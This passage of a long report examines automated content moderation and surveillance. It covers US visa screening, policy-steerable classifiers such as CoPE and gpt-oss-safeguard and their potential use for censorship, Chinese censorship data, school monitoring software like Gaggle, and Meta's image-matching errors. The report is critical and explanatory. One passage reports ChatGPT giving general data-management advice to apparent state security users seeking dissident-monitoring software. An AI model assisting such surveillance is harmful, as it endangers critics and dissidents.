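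Human reviewers can clear posts that software has wrongly flagged, but they cannot repair the harm done when people are too afraid to post. When people delete posts, they also make the government's screening harder, because the people whose posts remain visible are those who haven't heard of the screening or don't fear it.

### Journalists, leftists and researchers

On August 6, 2026, the Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, reported on an internal State Department memo that extended the screening to foreign journalists applying for US visas and to applicants for a visa for Canadian and Mexican workers. Lewis writes that the State Department would not confirm the memo, though its official X account and the White House's both shared the article. It was unclear when the change would take effect. A foreign correspondent's job can include posting the same kind of criticism of the government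 that the union members had stopped writing.

The grounds for refusing or revoking a visa have also widened. In October 2025 the State Department revoked the visas of six people over comments about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. In July 2026 Rubio announced a ban on visas for members of "far-left terrorist" and "aligned" groups who had taken part in activities including "economic sabotage". Sledge (2026), in *Rubio Is Trying to Keep Leftists Out of U.S*, reports fears that this phrase could cover people who support boycotts of Israel or campaigns to divest from fossil fuels. The department did not answer questions about its definitions, and more than three weeks later it was still unclear how the department meant to use the policy. The law already let it refuse visas to terrorists, so some advocates wondered whether the announcement was mainly publicity.

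Another State Department policy, which the department presented as a measure against censorship, affected people who work on content moderation. According to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*, a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked it in July 2026, ruling that a coalition of technology researchers would probably be able to show that it unlawfully targeted people for protected views and for their work on content moderation. Researchers in the same field carry out independent audits of classifiers, and the policy would have given foreign researchers who need permission to stay in the United States a reason to avoid the field.

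## Classifiers that apply any written policy

Most of the classifiers in the earlier cases learned from labelled posts and were not given the rule itself. A newer kind of classifier takes a written policy from the operator along with a post, and labels the post under that policy. The operator changes the rule by editing the text.

Two such models appeared in late 2025, and anyone can download them. In October, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It writes out its reasoning before giving a label, so the operator can see how it reached its decision. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) suggests that a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating. In December, the company Zentropi released CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator), which is smaller and doesn't give reasons for its labels.

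This flexibility reduces accuracy somewhat. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. In one internal test, the model had to label each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did so for 46.3% of texts and GPT-5, a bigger general model, for 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Accuracy on individual policies is higher than these scores, because a single error makes the whole text count as wrong. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, for example, a model that got each one right 92.6% of the time would score about 46.3%.

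### How CoPE learned to follow a rule

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes contradictory example training, which pairs the same post with policies that classify it differently. For example, a broad hate-speech policy might forbid a snide remark about immigrants, while a narrow one forbids only violent threats. The training data would then include the remark twice, labelled 1 under the broad policy and 0 under the narrow one. The model can't get both labels right just by learning what hate speech usually looks like, so it has to use the policy text.

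The method works only if each policy is unambiguous. To achieve this, the team wrote a policy, had another language model reword it without changing its meaning, and ran a labelling tool based on GPT-4 on the same posts under both wordings. People then read the posts whose labels differed, corrected the labels and rewrote the policy to remove the ambiguity. They repeated this until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 90. The team then made four stricter or looser versions of each finished policy. For some subjects, it made further versions by deleting a definition or a protected group.

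The team used these examples to adapt Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The adapted model runs on a single graphics card and labels a post in under a fifth of a second. Chakrabarti and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. Each cell gives the precision, then the share of violating posts that the model caught, both as percentages.

| Kind of harm | CoPE | GPT-4o |
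|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89 / 93 | 97 / 78 |
| Incivility | 93 / 87 | 64 / 89 |
| Sexual content | 96 / 83 | 95 / 72 |
| Self-harm | 83 / 93 | 84 / 93 |
| Harassment | 69 / 78 | 100 / 17 |

These results are strong for such a small model, but the test favored CoPE. The posts and policy versions held back for testing came from the same collection as the training data, with labels made in the same way. On Ethos, an outside set of hate-speech posts, CoPE and GPT-4o both had an F1 of 84, while two older classifiers with fixed rules scored 83 and 82. CoPE's advantage therefore comes mostly from its ability to switch rules, and much less from applying a familiar rule better.

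The model did worst on harassment, where 31% of its flags were wrong, and that share would probably be higher on an ordinary feed. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested only US English and did not compare error rates between demographic groups. They think contradictory training may reduce some biases, because the model can't rely on fixed associations, but nobody has tested this.

### The same post under two rules

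Suppose an operator gives CoPE one of these two policies:

- **Harassment:** Flag posts that threaten a private person, publish their address or urge others to confront them. Do not flag criticism of officials, however rude.
- **Insulting officials:** Flag posts that insult or ridicule a public official. Do not flag disputes between private people.

The correct labels for two invented posts are easy to work out.

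| Post | Harassment rule | Insult rule |
|---|---|---|
| "The interior minister is a coward and a thief." | Allowed | Flagged |
| "Here is my ex-wife's address. Go and frighten her." | Flagged | Allowed |

The first rule protects a woman from a mob and allows criticism of the minister. By changing two sentences, the operator has produced a second rule that flags the criticism and leaves the woman unprotected. A human reviewer who checked the post about the minister against the second rule would be right to confirm the flag.

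One person can change what a classifier that applies written policies flags by writing a new paragraph. With an older classifier, the operator would have had to collect posts about officials and pay people to label them. At the pace of HarMeme's annotators, labelling that dataset's 3,544 memes once would take about 500 hours. Text is quicker to label, but the labellers can still see what the classifier is for, and can refuse or tell a journalist.

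Smaller edits can do as much damage. If the operator replaced "a public official" with the minister's name, the flagged posts would be the kind of list that DISARM could produce, without any training on who attacks whom. Deleting one religion from a list of protected groups would leave its members unprotected while the rest of the policy looked the same. CoPE should follow that second edit fairly well, because its training included deletions of this kind. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that whether their training policies were wise was "immaterial" to the process. That makes sense as engineering, since a model that didn't follow odd rules would be less useful to a forum whose rules are odd but harmless. But CoPE can output only 0 or 1, so unlike a chatbot it cannot refuse to apply a policy.

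None of the seven subjects in CoPE's training was political speech, so its accuracy on the insult rule is unknown. The rule is realistic. Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025), an annual survey by a US non-profit, describes amendments passed by Georgia's parliament in February 2025 that punish insulting public officials with up to 45 days in prison. Prosecutors later used them against people who had criticised the government online. Germany has prosecuted people over memes about politicians under its laws on insult and hate speech. Neither example shows that the country uses a classifier like CoPE. The US immigration guidance on "anti-American views" could serve as a policy for such a classifier with little editing, though no one has shown that the government has used it that way.

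### Counting the governments that require machine removal

Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can enforce any policy creates "obvious risks", and that CoPE could make state censorship more effective. As evidence of demand, they cite a count of at least 21 countries whose laws require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social and religious speech.

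The count comes from *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson, 2023), Freedom House's survey of 70 countries for that year. The web version gives 21 in its key findings, but 22 is probably the better number because it appears in the web version's main text and in the PDF edition's key findings.

Funk and colleagues' count includes countries that push platforms towards automation only by setting very short deadlines for removing banned material. India's rules explicitly require scanning. After officials ordered YouTube and Twitter to block a BBC documentary about Prime Minister Narendra Modi in early 2023, both companies had to scan for further copies. Vietnam gives platforms one day to remove "toxic" content, and its authorities have demanded that they use AI to do it. Nigeria allows 48 hours, but it was unclear how far the government enforced this.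 The count therefore measures legal pressure on platforms, not how many governments run classifiers themselves or how many legitimate posts the software removed.

The figure is also old, since the survey covered June 2022 to May 2023. Freedom House did not update it in the key findings of its 2025 edition or in the main essay of its 2026 edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026). The 2026 survey covered only 38 countries, so a new total would not be comparable. In India, at least, the pressure has grown. In February 2026 the government cut the deadline for platforms to remove content flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three. Vesteinsson notes that this leaves little time for careful evaluation and pushes platforms to remove posts when in doubt.

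### Flagging dissent in China and Russia

In March 2025, TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* described a leaked database of 133,000 items for a language model that flags content the Chinese government would consider sensitive. One item is a plea for help over police officers who were extorting business owners, and hiding it protects those officers. Others include a complaint about rural poverty and a news report about a corrupt Communist Party member.

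The database also contains written instructions on how to classify and rank the items, which serve much the same purpose as the policy an operator gives to CoPE. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) counts 38 categories, some as ordinary as sports, and notes that the dataset's exact origin is unknown. The leak is good evidence that someone was building such a system, but it doesn't establish how accurate the system was or what happened to the people whose posts it flagged.

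The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, describes AI working alongside China's thousands of human censors, although some analysts took the leak as a sign that AI was replacing them. In Carnegie's account, software makes the first pass and people make the final judgement, particularly in ambiguous cases, because Chinese internet users disguise criticism in slang and coded phrases that take deep cultural knowledge to decode. Researchers recommend the same arrangement as a safeguard for hate-speech classifiers. In China's system, reviewers who understand the coded language make the censorship more accurate and catch more dissent.

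OpenAI's threat reports show people asking for similar tools. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI describes banning accounts that appeared linked to Chinese government entities. Some users had asked ChatGPT to draft proposals for large-scale systems to monitor social media. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), users also wanted help profiling dissidents. OpenAI thought the requests came from individuals acting on their own rather than from institutional projects.

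OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) describes a more detailed request. Users who were probably in China, and whose vocabulary suggested links to the public security system, asked ChatGPT for a concept for software that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send risk notifications. Such a system would target people by design, because it starts with a list of them, as the US visa analysts did. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI banned the accounts and could not establish which institution, if any, the users worked for. OpenAI sees only what people type into its own products, so its reports are better evidence of what users intend than of what systems they have working.

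The CoPE paper has thinner evidence on Russia. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, openly uses machine learning to find "unwanted" content, reportedly with high accuracy. They rely on a book chapter from 2021, before models like CoPE existed, and give no error rate. Russia has also used much blunter methods more recently, and Vesteinsson reports that it restricted mobile internet in Moscow for 19 days in March 2026. A government willing to do this can silence a city without a classifier, though a classifier is cheaper and attracts less anger in ordinary times.

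### What small communities gain

A large platform can hire annotators and train a classifier for each of its rules, but the volunteers who run a Discord server or a section of Reddit usually have to accept a classifier built around someone else's idea of harm. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that CoPE would let these groups write their own standards and run the model on their own hardware, without sending members' messages to a large company.

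An LGBTQ+ forum, for instance, could write a rule that allows slurs unless they are aimed at another user. The services that Hartmann and colleagues audited had no such rule, and they wrongly flagged some reclaimed slurs. Members could read the forum's rule, argue about it and, if they thought it was wrong, change it the same afternoon.

Nobody has tested whether CoPE would follow that exception reliably. Its makers also avoided policies that require the model to infer an author's intentions, but recognizing a friendly slur can depend on that inference. Communities that don't write in English would be relying on a model that its makers have not tested in their language. Easier editing speeds up only the technical part of changing a policy. Meta took four years to drop its ban on calling listed people "shaheed" because it could not agree on a new rule, and a steerable classifier would not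 have resolved that disagreement.

It's hard to say whether communities or censors gain more. China already had the money and staff to assemble 133,000 examples, so a free 9-billion-parameter model adds little to what it can do. The model would make the most difference to groups that have a rule to enforce but no budget for annotators, such as the Discord volunteers, a provincial police force, or a ministry in a poorer country.

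### Licences, bans and published rules

Chakrabarti and colleagues' main remedy is licensing. They released CoPE under an OpenRAIL licence, which allows free use but forbids certain purposes. For models of this kind, they suggest terms that prohibit mass surveillance, protect users' privacy, bind anyone who receives a copy, and let the licensor restrict the model after a violation. They concede that enforcement is difficult and expect the terms to help mainly where the rule of law is respected.

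Such a licence could deter a company that sells software to police forces, has lawyers and wants to protect its reputation. It would hardly deter a government that can ignore a foreign licensor, and the licensor cannot switch off a copy on a government's own server. The suggested terms also have a gap, because a platform that deletes every insult to a minister without recording who wrote it is censoring people but arguably not conducting mass surveillance.

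OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard about three weeks after the October threat report, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model freely. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) says the company's usage policy for its open models also applies. OpenAI can ban a ChatGPT user who asks for help with monitoring dissidents, but it has no comparable way to stop that person from running gpt-oss-safeguard on posts collected elsewhere.

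A company that keeps a model on its own servers can ban users, as the June 2026 bans show, but banned users can go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations* reports that two Chinese models run locally, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, helped with the monitoring. Hosting also reduces privacy for legitimate users. A forum for abuse survivors, for example, would have to send its members' posts to the company, which would have to monitor how its customers use the model to catch misuse.

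Publishing the policy is the safeguard that suits this technology best. CoPE's rule is a page of text, whereas an older classifier's rule is implicit in thousands of labels. If an operator published the exact text and named the model, outsiders could run the same model on test posts and see what it flags. The wording would have to be exact because small changes can alter a language model's labels. Spammers and abusers could also use the page to test ways to evade the classifier, so an operator might reasonably withhold some details about spam, but would have much less reason to withhold a rule on political speech.

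Publication still depends on the operator's honesty or on a law that compels it. Bluesky does not publicly define the labels it applies for Turkey, and Meta keeps its list of dangerous organisations secret. An operator could also publish one policy and run another, which an auditor could detect only by comparing the published policy with real decisions. Publication also doesn't give people the power to change an unjust rule. Georgia's insult law was public when prosecutors charged people under it.

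## Software that scans students' messages for danger

Thousands of US school districts use software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices. The best-known product, Gaggle, reaches roughly 1,500 districts and 6 million students, according to *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). That investigation, for the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, is named after a question one student typed into a search engine. Because students log in with school accounts, the school knows at once who wrote the flagged words. People check Gaggle's flags before the school acts, so the product is a useful test of human review.

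### From a school laptop to the police

Gaggle scans what students write and search for on school laptops, day and night, and what they do on their own devices while logged into a school account. When the software finds possible signs of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to a reviewer at the company. If the reviewer thinks the problem might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, by phone if the danger seems imminent. School staff then decide whether to talk to the student, call the parents or involve the police. In rare cases, when nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

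*Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives* (Keierleber, 2022) reports interviews with eight former Gaggle reviewers. Gaggle used as many as 600 contractors at a time for the first check and paid hundreds of them about $10 an hour. Contractors described their training as a slideshow and an online quiz, and said they felt pressure to review 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, replied that some people make decisions faster than others. A spokeswoman called the contractors "the very, very first pass" and said they passed anything doubtful to a smaller team of employees, who contacted the schools. These accounts are four years old, and Gaggle may have changed its practices since.

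Some of Gaggle's competitors may have no human reviewers. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Ten companies said they used AI to flag students' activity, but only six mentioned a team of human reviewers. Twelve said they monitored students around the clock.

### Two-thirds of the alerts in Lawrence

Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis of the district's records (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). Precision was therefore a little over one-third, even though Gaggle's reviewers should already have removed the obvious mistakes.

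The company's reviewers had probably removed a great many false alarms. One former contractor told Keierleber that "99% of the time" the material the software flagged was harmless, such as pictures of sunsets and essays about the Second World War. If that impression is roughly right, the reviewers raised precision from about 1% to about a third. Low precision is normal when real danger is rare. The Lawrence figures don't show how many students in danger the software missed.

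The school's own check sometimes depended on whether students happened to have copies of the deleted files. Gaggle's software wrongly flagged some photography students' work as nudity and deleted the pictures from their school accounts. The school called the students to the principal's office, where those with copies on their own devices could show that the pictures were innocent. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

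In Vancouver, Washington, the software issued alerts about almost 2,200 students, about 10% of the district's enrolment, in the year to October 2024. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four students, perhaps because they write more fiction. One sophomore had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. School staff defend even the false alarms, and a counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that these gave her a chance to meet students she didn't yet know. That defence is fair if a false alarm leads to nothing worse than an awkward conversation.

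### Arrests, suspensions and involuntary examinations

A flagged message can lead to a student's arrest. In August 2023, classmates at a Tennessee middle school teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican. When a friend asked in an online chat what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." The monitoring software Gaggle flagged the message, and officers arrested her before the morning was over. Her parents say in a lawsuit that they could not speak to her until the next day and that officers strip-searched her. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

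Anyone who read the whole chat could have seen that the message was a bad joke. But Tennessee passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves schools little room to consider context. Patterson told Lurye that the school had not used Gaggle as intended and should have treated the message as a "teachable moment". Gaggle's reviewers pass on doubtful items because they expect a school official to look again. If the official has to call the police about anything that resembles a threat, the low threshold that suits a counsellor also makes it easy for a student to be arrested.

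Officials can also punish a student even when they know the context. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, describes a high-school student in Marana, Arizona, who was drafting an email to a teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it without saving or sending it. Monitoring software captured it, and the principal phoned within an hour. The mother explained the joke, and the student had a clean disciplinary record, but the school still suspended him.

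Alerts about self-harm can lead to students being hospitalised involuntarily. Officers in Polk County, Florida, told the school board that their safety programme had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, leading to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act lets the authorities order a mental health examination of someone who may be a danger to themselves or others. The figures don't show how many of these hospitalisations were necessary. Hospitalisation could save the life of a student about to attempt suicide, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember it as traumatic.

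### Thousands of screenshots without a password

Gaggle has to copy students' words and show them to the people who check its flags. When reporters asked the Vancouver district what kind of writing set off alerts, the district sent them links to screenshots of flagged writing, not realising that anyone with a link could open them. The reporters could read almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, including poems, college essays and writing about depression, addiction and eating disorders. Some contained students' names.

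The district apologised. Gaggle now requires a login to open the links, but only after 72 hours. The company says they have to work without one until then because staff often receive urgent alerts on their phones late at night.

### Why LGBTQ students may be flagged more often

In the Vancouver screenshots, Bryan and Lurye found at least six students who had potentially been outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family.

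One likely cause was that Gaggle searched for words including "gay" and "lesbian". A spokeswoman said this helped the company find students who were being harassed. A reviewer told Keierleber that he read chats in which teenagers came out to their friends. After critics accused it of discrimination, Gaggle stopped flagging such words in 2023, citing "greater acceptance of LGBTQ youth" (Mollenkamp, 2025, *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?*). GoGuardian, a competitor, told EFF that it had made a similar change. But EFF found that monitoring tools still commonly flagged LGBTQ resources for containing words like "sex" and "breasts".

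Removing keywords cannot solve the whole problem, because a classifier that correctly detects despair will still flag LGBTQ teenagers more often than their peers. They are more likely to have depression or suicidal thoughts, and many look for support online. The surrounding text may also reveal why they are unhappy. One Vancouver student's flagged diary described life with homophobic parents. A counsellor who reads such an entry may be able to help, but calling the parents could put the student in danger.

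There is good evidence that these disclosures happen, but much less on how often. The six students come from one district's records, and the Durham case rests on the advocate's account. A campaigner at the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told Mollenkamp that the tools flag LGBTQ students far more often than others, but gave no rates. The companies could not supply them either, since a US Senate investigation found in 2022 that four of the largest had taken no steps to check for bias. An anonymous survey asking students about their identity and any alerts they knew of could measure the difference without creating a list of LGBTQ students.

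### How colleges used Social Sentinel to watch protests

Gaggle's disclosures were a side effect of looking for students in danger, but customers can also use similar products for other purposes. Social Sentinel sold colleges a service that scanned public social media posts for signs that students might harm themselves or others. An investigation by the Dallas Morning News and the University of California, Berkeley, published as the Pulitzer Center's *Tracked* (2022), found that at least 37 colleges had used it since 2015, some of them to monitor protests.

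Before a US senator's town hall in 2017, an analyst for the campus police at Kennesaw State University in Georgia entered information about demonstrators and protest groups into the service. A police briefing for the event named a 19-year-old activist from a nearby college. At the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, campus police used the service to monitor protests against a Confederate statue, the only use shown in the records the university released.

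Customers could add their own search terms, so using the software to monitor protests did not require retraining a model. At North Carolina A&T, a Social Sentinel employee suggested terms related to protests over a cheerleader's complaint that the university had mishandled her report of rape. The university's social media manager replied, "Yes, please add these in." A senior university official denies that the university used the service to monitor the protests and says the company was trying to sell it an extra feature. The reporters found no evidence that the feature cost more.

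Human review did not protect students at Kennesaw State or Chapel Hill, because the campus police who read the results were the people looking for protesters. Social Sentinel was also partly responsible, because its sales representatives told colleges that the service could help with "forestalling" protests, even though its co-founder, Gary Margolis, said publicly that targeting individuals or groups was "not OK". The company also explained in a paper how alerts could help identify "leaders or agitators". Navigate360, which bought Social Sentinel in 2020, called the investigation inaccurate and outdated, and its chief executive said the service could not monitor protests.

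The service seems to have been little better at its official purpose. The reporters analysed nearly 4,200 flagged posts and found no evidence that an alert had saved a student's life. According to Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), some college officials put the "false positive rate" at close to 99%, almost certainly meaning the share of flagged posts that were harmless. The University of North Carolina ended its contract after the first story appeared.

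### Have the alerts saved lives?

Schools that use Gaggle have much more persuasive stories. Susan Enfield, then superintendent of Highline Public Schools near Seattle, told Keierleber that Gaggle had found a student's suicide note early one morning, in time for staff to respond. Another Highline student, who staff believed might be a trafficking victim, asked for help by writing messages that the student knew a staff member would read. In Gaggle (2021), a letter to US senators, a Tennessee school official describes getting mental health support for a girl after the software found her detailed suicide plan. Lawrence officials say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

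Some of these cases deserve to be taken seriously. A private document may be the only place where a teenager mentions a plan, and even some reviewers who criticised Gaggle believed their work had protected children. Gaggle claims to have saved 1,400 lives in a single school year, but no one can know from the alerts alone that those students would otherwise have died.

Neosho, Missouri, averaged two student suicides a year before adopting GoGuardian's Beacon and had none for a period afterwards, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. Numbers that small vary a lot by chance, and a district that buys such software after bad years may well see fewer suicides even without it.

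*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* offers stronger evidence. It compares 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon to 1,236 others using difference-in-differences, which measures how the gap between two groups changes over time. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for demographics and region.

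By its own account, the study supports only limited conclusions about cause. Counties that bought Beacon may also have hired counsellors or recovered differently from the pandemic, and county-level data cannot show whether an alert reached any of the students concerned. GoGuardian (2025) repeats the caveat about cause when promoting the result, but the company's footnote describes the analysis with the words "We analyzed", which casts doubt on the study's independence. The result is also about Beacon, so it provides little evidence about Gaggle.

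Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software measurably reduces suicide or violence. A 2023 study by RAND, a research organisation, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. An essay in Time points out that researchers have not documented how many at-risk students the software misses or what happens to the students it flags. Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND researcher, argued that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as employing one more counsellor.

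Monitoring may also make students harder to help. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit group, more than half of students said they didn't share their true thoughts online because they were being monitored. A Vancouver counsellor who considered Gaggle good at catching self-harm said students find a workaround once they know about the flags.

### Districts that stopped and students who sued

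Some districts have decided that the benefits do not justify the risks. Minneapolis announced that it would stop using Gaggle in July 2022, and Durham's school board voted to stop in 2023. Most of Durham's staff had found the software helpful during a trial, but the district decided not to risk outing more students or damaging students' trust in adults.

In Lawrence, student journalists persuaded the district to exempt them from monitoring in 2024. Nine current and former students sued in August 2025, alleging that the district had searched their files illegally and violated their right to free speech. The district denied this and argued that the software "merely flagged" material without restricting speech (Lawrence Journal-World). But monitoring can also restrict speech when students write less because they expect someone to read their work.

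The district had meanwhile replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a school board vote, and argued that the change should end the case. Judge Kathryn Vratil disagreed in April 2026 (The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*). She dismissed the claims of students who had graduated, and those against the school board and two administrators, but let the constitutional claims against the district continue. In July she ordered the district to pay about $113,000 in legal fees and costs for failing to answer the students' records requests on time (Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*). She has not yet ruled on whether the monitoring is constitutional.

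The suspended student in Marana has also sued, and the case is before a state trial court. Dunn thinks the case is strong because the US Supreme Court held in 2021 that schools have only limited authority over what students say off campus. A school-owned laptop and a school email account could complicate that argument, since Marana had warned students that it scanned their email.

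## The Colombian police cartoon and Meta's image-matching bank

A mistake by someone who checks a school's alerts usually affects one student, but one Meta reviewer's mistake can remove every copy of a picture, because software stores reviewers' decisions about some images and applies them to matching copies. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how this happened to a drawing that broke no rule.

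### A comment with three views

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted the cartoon as a comment on someone else's post. The cartoon imitates the crest of the National Police. It shows three figures in police uniform with raised batons, kicking and beating a person who lies bleeding beside a book and a pencil. The motto reads "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

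At some point a Meta reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to the criminal-groups section of a bank of images that break the company's rule on dangerous organisations. In January 2022 the software matched the user's comment with the banked image and removed the comment. The comment was 16 months old and had three views, and nobody had reported it.

The user appealed. Meta kept the comment offline but changed the reason to a violation of its policy on violence and incitement. Whoever handled the appeal had apparently noticed that the cartoon didn't promote a criminal group, but still upheld the removal. Knowing that the software had already removed the comment may have influenced that decision, though one case can't prove automation bias. When the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta admitted that both reasons were wrong and restored the comment, about a month after removing it.

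Meta had removed other copies of the cartoon. In all, 215 users appealed and 210 (98%) won. The Oversight Board knows the total number of copies Meta removed, but Meta barred it from publishing the number, arguing that the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The Board said only that the number was significant even for a company of Meta's size. Meta eventually reversed all the remaining removals and the resulting strikes and account restrictions.

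The decision doesn't give the date when the reviewer added the cartoon to the bank, so it is also unknown how long the cartoon stayed there. It remained for at least a month after Meta removed the user's comment.

### How a picture becomes a fingerprint

Meta's Media Matching Service converts each banked image into a hash, a short string of data that identifies the image, and searches other posts for the same hash.

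A simple version of the method shrinks a picture to a grid of eight by eight grey squares. It writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, which gives a fingerprint of 64 digits. Resizing or compressing the picture changes only a few digits, whereas two unrelated pictures differ in about half of them. The software then counts the differences between each new upload and every image in the bank. If the limit is six, a copy with three differences is a match and a new drawing with 30 is not. (Real systems use longer fingerprints, and the Board's decision doesn't give Meta's method or limit.)

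The operator chooses what happens after a match. According to the Oversight Board, a bank can delete the post, cover it with a warning or leave it alone. It can also show guidance to a reviewer looking at a banked image. Some banks check only new uploads, while others search posts already online, which is presumably how the software found a comment from 2020.

A classifier, such as the research models for memes, estimates whether an image is harmful, even if nobody has seen that image before. In a comment to the Board, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) inferred that Meta's bank instead held fingerprints of content the company had already identified as violating. The matching software does not assess the cartoon's meaning. As far as anyone has reported, every picture it removed was a copy of the banked one, so a test of matching accuracy would not have revealed the mistake, which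 was the cartoon's inclusion in the bank.

That makes a bank much easier to repair than a classifier. Someone only had to delete one entry to fix the cartoon problem. In an early Oversight Board case, a nudity classifier removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer, although the picture had "Breast Cancer" written across the top in Portuguese. To fix that, Meta had to improve how its systems read text in images. Over 30 days in 2023, the change sent 2,500 more items to human reviewers instead of removing them, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*.

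### The same number of errors, all on one picture

Banks don't necessarily produce more mistakes than separate reviews. Reviewers wrongly upheld five of the 215 removals on appeal, or about 2%. If reviewers misjudge acceptable images at the same rate, those who judge 1,000 copies of one such image separately will wrongly remove about 20. If one reviewer decides for every copy, there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 are removed and otherwise none are, so the expected number of wrongful removals is still 20.

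Removing 20 of a political cartoon's 1,000 copies at random barely affects its circulation, but removing all 1,000 takes its criticism off the platform.

Meta told the Oversight Board that two reviewers must agree before an image goes into a bank under the dangerous-organisations policy. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about an acceptable image only 0.04% of the time, and the expected number of wrongful removals in the example would fall from 20 to 0.4. But two people with the same training and guidelines are likely to misread the same picture in the same way. Meta blamed the cartoon's entry on "a human reviewer", and the Board's decision doesn't explain whether a second person agreed or the check failed.

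### Why satire and protest images are exposed

Satire often borrows the look of its target. A reviewer who didn't recognise the Colombian police crest could have mistaken a badge showing armed men for a gang's emblem, although nobody has established that this happened. Reviewers have also misread satire about groups that really are on Meta's list. In the Oversight Board's *Cartoon showing Taliban oppression against women* (2024), Meta removed a political cartoon under the same policy, even though that policy allows posts that condemn a dangerous organisation, and restored it after the Board raised the case.

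People also spread protest images by copying them, so a cartoon wrongly added to the bank may have far more copies than a family photograph. An image fingerprint contains no information about the caption, so the same picture produces a match whether someone posts it to celebrate violence or to denounce it.

Many users say that Meta's systems miss this kind of context. In February 2024 Meta received more than seven million appeals over removals for hate speech, and eight in ten of the users who appealed chose a new option to explain what they had meant. According to the Oversight Board, one in three of them said the post was a joke and one in five said it was meant to raise awareness. Some were surely making excuses, but a reviewer, unlike a fingerprint match, can take their explanations into account.

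There is no evidence that Meta's reviewer acted on purpose, but an official who controlled a bank could deliberately delete a particular cartoon from a whole platform with a single entry. The official could do this without a written rule against insulting officials. The matches would also produce a list of everyone who had posted the cartoon. India used a similar method when it had YouTube and Twitter scan for copies of the BBC documentary about Modi.

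### 210 successful appeals and no correction

The reviewers who handled the appeals were right about 98% of the time, and each correct decision restored one post. None of those decisions removed the cartoon from the bank, so the software could keep deleting copies, including new ones. Users who didn't appeal did not get their posts back until the Board intervened.

Meta had a system for noticing such patterns. Around the time it removed the user's comment, the number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team. A month later, Meta still had not reviewed the cartoon or removed it from the bank. Apparently nobody who received the alert was responsible for acting on it, and the Oversight Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for re-checking banked images.

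The Board learned of the case because one user's appeal failed. Users who win their appeals have no reason to go to the Board, and the Colombian user was presumably one of the five who lost. If the reviewers had decided all 215 appeals correctly, the cartoon might have stayed in the bank much longer.

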